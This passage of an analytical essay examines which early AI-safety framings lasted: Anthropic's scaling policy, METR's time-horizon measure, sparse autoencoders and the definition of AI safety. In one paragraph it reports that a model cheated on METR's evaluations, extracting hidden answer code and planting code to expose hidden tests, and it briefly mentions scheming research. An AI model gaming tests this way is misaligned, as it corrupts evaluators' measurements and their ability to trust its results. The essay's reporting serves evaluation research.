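The pledge was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer rushing towards catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 rewrite at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent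 a credible signal that a Risk Report cannot. They came to think that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. The third option seemed most honest to them, but they feared that other companies would copy the weakening without the new reports.

The vocabulary has lasted better than the pledge, but the meanings of its terms keep changing. Before the rewrite, one threshold described a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The rewrite changed this to a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated the threshold again by August 2026.

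*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic came close to the threshold, which by then concerned AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. On 9 November 2026, the company published an assessment concluding that its newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. Both statements can be true, but they give an outsider very little to check.

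Independent checks by METR did not remove the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also studied the company's research from the inside and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes a doubling but also a rate well below it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

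In the same month, Anthropic chose to do something close to what its abandoned pledge might have required. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training its next model, and delayed the start by at least six weeks to meet them. The company said no incident had prompted this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

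The published policy lasted despite evidence against its main purpose. It was supposed to bind a company and persuade others that danger had arrived. Its author reported that it mostly failed to persuade others, then removed most of the binding commitments. People kept it because it also served the more modest purpose of getting companies to disclose what they were doing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

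Broad review by outsiders was also a known alternative, but it had little support. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such reviewers would help create them by showing demand. A few months later METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, so outside review was at least feasible once a company gave access.

The parts of these policies that lasted were the ones that were harder to change. A policy's contents are easy to revise, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Abandoning the document altogether is much harder now that legislators in three places ask for one, which is quite good evidence that being first mattered for the form. But legislators are also outsiders of a sort, and they could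 have asked for something other than published frameworks. They may have chosen frameworks because they liked the idea or because the companies already had them, and the companies' own documents can't show which.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a younger framing with a much more precise measure. METR introduced it in March 2025 as a way to express a model's ability in units of human working time. It gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and scores the difficulty of each task by how long people take to do it. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple version of the curve is

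*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

Most benchmarks produce a percentage that means little to anyone who has not seen the questions, while nearly everybody understands an afternoon's work. METR's time horizon chart also showed a steady exponential trend, which encouraged people to extend it. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters did so, citing the *AI 2027* scenario (an influential story about how AI could soon take over its own development) and its later updates. MIT Technology Review thought that people often misread the chart because its measures are complicated,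 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In May 2026 METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. When a model passes most of the hardest tasks, the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond anything METR has tested. Suppose the 20 longest tasks each take 16 hours and the curve's *b* is 1. A model that completes 15 of them has an estimated horizon of 48 hours, and one that completes 18 has an estimated horizon of 144 hours. Luck or flawed tasks could easily account for the three-task difference that triples the estimate.

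When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR said that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected cheating and on whether it counted those runs as successes, counted them as failures or discarded them.

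By September METR, which invented the time horizon, was also relying on other evidence. To assess Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. It mainly wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. For its inside study of Anthropic, it used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

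In November METR published a new version of the chart that added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the update. In the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the earlier test of agents doing open-ended research, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results.

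Naam goes further. He argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a program must be able to grade them, and that data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI show much shorter horizons. He finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal research tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He is arguing for a position and focuses on the companies whose data support it, although he says that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

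Naam rejects the forecasts built on METR's chart, but his alternative still measures AI in the chart's unit, hours of human work at a given success rate. This is strong evidence that the framing was useful and not merely early, because a critic with no stake in METR's version found it the natural way to state his case. He may have kept the unit partly for convenience, since his numbers would be hard to compare with the forecasts in any other.

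Switching to a different unit would have moderate drawbacks. METR can compare old and new models only if it keeps measuring the same thing, so it would lose the trend that made the chart famous. But keeping the old method is expensive. Timing three people on a 16-hour task takes 48 hours of work, while timing them on a month-long task of about 160 working hours takes 480, which costs $72,000 at $150 an hour. That may be one reason METR now estimates the length of some tasks.

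The time horizon also deserves credit for lasting alongside alternatives that had funding. People used Epoch's index and companies' measurements of their own staff's AI use as well as METR's chart. The time horizon's unit and name have lasted, but its original task set has not, and confidence in extending the trend line has weakened. Twenty months is a short time, though, and the framing would look much less durable if AI companies stopped publishing anything measured in hours.

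### Sparse autoencoders

METR changed its own measure. With sparse autoencoders, a method in mechanistic interpretability, a prominent follower did the rejecting.

At each stage of its computation, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that turns this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it. Researchers train it to keep the following sum small:

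*(error in the rebuilt list) + λ × (total size of the entries in the longer list)*

The first term stops the network from losing information, the second pushes entries towards zero, and the weight *λ* sets the balance between them. If the method works, each nonzero entry, called a feature, stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as legal language or French text. The appealing framing was that researchers could break a model into readable parts, list them, and look for the dangerous ones.

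Researchers rushed to the method after 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied it to their own models. Interpretability was already attracting newcomers for reasons that had little to do with whether its framing was right. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If they are right, many of the newcomers were copying, and the urn model would predict that the framing lasts.

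Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, after a linear probe did better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. By late 2025, the publication Transformer was reporting that the company was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work more generally.

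The test suggests why this framing was easier to overturn than a company safety policy. The contrary evidence came from a direct comparison on a practical task, so nobody could call the result a matter of definition. The alternative was old, familiar and cheap, and needed no funder. The team could switch easily, since people who can train an autoencoder can train a probe, and their salaries did not depend on the method. Sceptical outsiders in natural language processing, the older academic study of computers and language, had also complained for some time that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods because they paid too little attention to mainstream conferences.

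This case is some evidence that many followers can overturn a framing as well as entrench it. A large group of followers is more likely to include people with the skills, computers and independence to run a comparison the founders have not run. In the urn model, a decisive test that takes few resources raises *e*, the share of people who choose for themselves. But the case supports this only weakly, because one well-placed team did the work, and it was a follower only in the sense that it had adopted a method others had made popular.

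The case against sparse autoencoders as detectors of harmful requests does not apply to their use for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Linear probes can't do that, because they need labelled examples of whatever they are meant to find. The wider framing of interpretability, that people should look inside models to make them safe, also survived, judging by Goodfire's size and by how often researchers still cite Google DeepMind's interpretability papers.

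Some critics think the wider framing should have been dropped too. In a reply to Transformer, a reader who runs an AI safety programme recalled supporting a wave of interpretability teams in 2021 and later concluding that the work had not progressed beyond mapping small parts of models under artificial conditions. They thought the promise of interpretability had made it easier for companies to build larger models they did not understand. This criticism is harder to test than a probe's accuracy, which may partly explain why it has had less effect.

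### What counts as AI safety

The oldest of these framings concerns what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three views. The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about disasters from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners look for ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is and suggest how to reduce the total risk.

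Researchers have found that people in AI safety often endorse a broad definition of the field but act as if a narrow one were true. In 2016, for example, an influential paper defined the field by unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, which would include a biased hiring program. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, justified its research by the catastrophe that could follow if an advanced system's goals did not match ours. People in the field have tended to treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

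Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want one that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps reduce harm. The Engineering Conception fails the first requirement because it leaves out theoretical arguments about why an AI system might seek power, which almost everyone counts as AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception draws what they consider an arbitrary line between kinds of harm. The Safety Conception covers all these projects. They therefore think researchers on both sides of the line should work together more and both should have a voice in policy.

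One objection is that a definition this broad includes everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it still leaves out much ethical work on AI, such as work on who has legitimate power, how to compensate people whom AI has already harmed, or how AI could help people flourish. A stronger objection concerns priorities: someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility could accept the broad definition and still want a separate community, with its own funders and meetings, to work on extinction. The definition does not rule this out, but they argue against a sharp boundary under any name, because it determines who reads whose work and whom officials consult. Their case that removing the boundary would reduce harm rests on argument rather than evidence.

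*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is general enough for most people to share, from a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. Many people can accept the concept of AI safety while objecting to a conception that takes a particular stance on whether artificial general intelligence is desirable and what place it has in human history. On this reading, the concept has lasted because it is vague, while particular conceptions remain open to challenge.

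The boundary also affects which problem areas look new. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list private concentration of power and resources among the subjects that researchers on fairness and accountability already study. MacAskill lists the concentration of power among the neglected problems that AI safety should take up, though his concern is somewhat different because it extends to coups. Still, a founder inside AI safety may think an area is empty only because the people working on it go to different conferences and use a different name for it.

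Transformer argues that the field's separate institutions give its ideas too little scrutiny. Researchers publish on preprint servers and on LessWrong, a community forum, and many of them share funders, offices and friends. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding mainstream machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Transformer also reports that a group of researchers warned about studies of scheming, in which AI systems pursue hidden aims. A small set of overlapping writers produced most of these papers, and the group feared they would over-interpret what the systems did, as researchers who taught language to apes had done 50 years earlier.

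The first defence is that conference publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Several readers thought the criticism was out of date. One wrote that fellowship programmes used to recruit mainly from the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where most interested people were, but now deliberately look for outsiders. The same reader thought that companies, government institutes, startups, charities and universities together made the field more varied than a comparable part of academia. Another wrote that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute could fund only half of the projects it wanted to support in a £15 million grant round.

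Those replies are good evidence that outsiders can now enter the field, but weaker evidence that they can change its framing, and the two groups may have been addressing different questions. An academic who accepts a grant to work on scheming, for example, has joined the field without changing its idea of the threat. One reader went further and argued that fast progress requires insularity, which would be a reason to keep the boundary even if it began by accident.

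The narrow definition of AI safety, centred on catastrophe, has lasted without being tested much, because no experiment can refute a definition. The broader alternative was well known and had its own research community, but it lacked the backing of the donors who pay for most AI safety work. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Switching would be hard because organisations, fellowships and hiring habits have grown up around the narrower idea. People outside the field do frame the problem differently. Given this evidence, the narrow definition could have lasted because it was early and well funded, or because people in the field have a considered view that catastrophe matters most and donors were persuaded by it.

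### Which parts tend to last

In these cases, the parts that lasted were those that others had built on and that were easy to keep. Publishing a safety policy takes a company little effort, and legislators have written the practice into their rules. Hours of human work are a convenient unit for both forecasters and their critics. People can use the phrase "AI safety" without committing to much.

People dropped the parts of early framings that were hard to keep or easy to check. Pausing could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading companies. Comparing an autoencoder with a probe takes only a competent team and an ordinary set of labelled examples. METR could see that it was running out of tasks hard enough for the models it tested. Parts that were easy to keep and impossible to check, such as the boundary of the field, stayed, so their survival is very weak evidence of their quality.

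This makes the framing half of the premium harder for a founder to estimate. Suppose 70% of a framing's value to an area comes from a demanding commitment and 30% from the form in which companies publish it. If everyone keeps the form and drops the commitment, 70% of the value is lost, but an observer who looks at the documents will think the framing has lasted completely. A founder who cares about the result would do better to get the commitment into a law, or into something else that many people depend on, while the area is still small.

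Four cases are too few to estimate how often framings last. As with the staffing records, choosing well-known cases favours the ones that lasted. Three of the four date from 2023 or later, so people may still drop the parts that have lasted so far.
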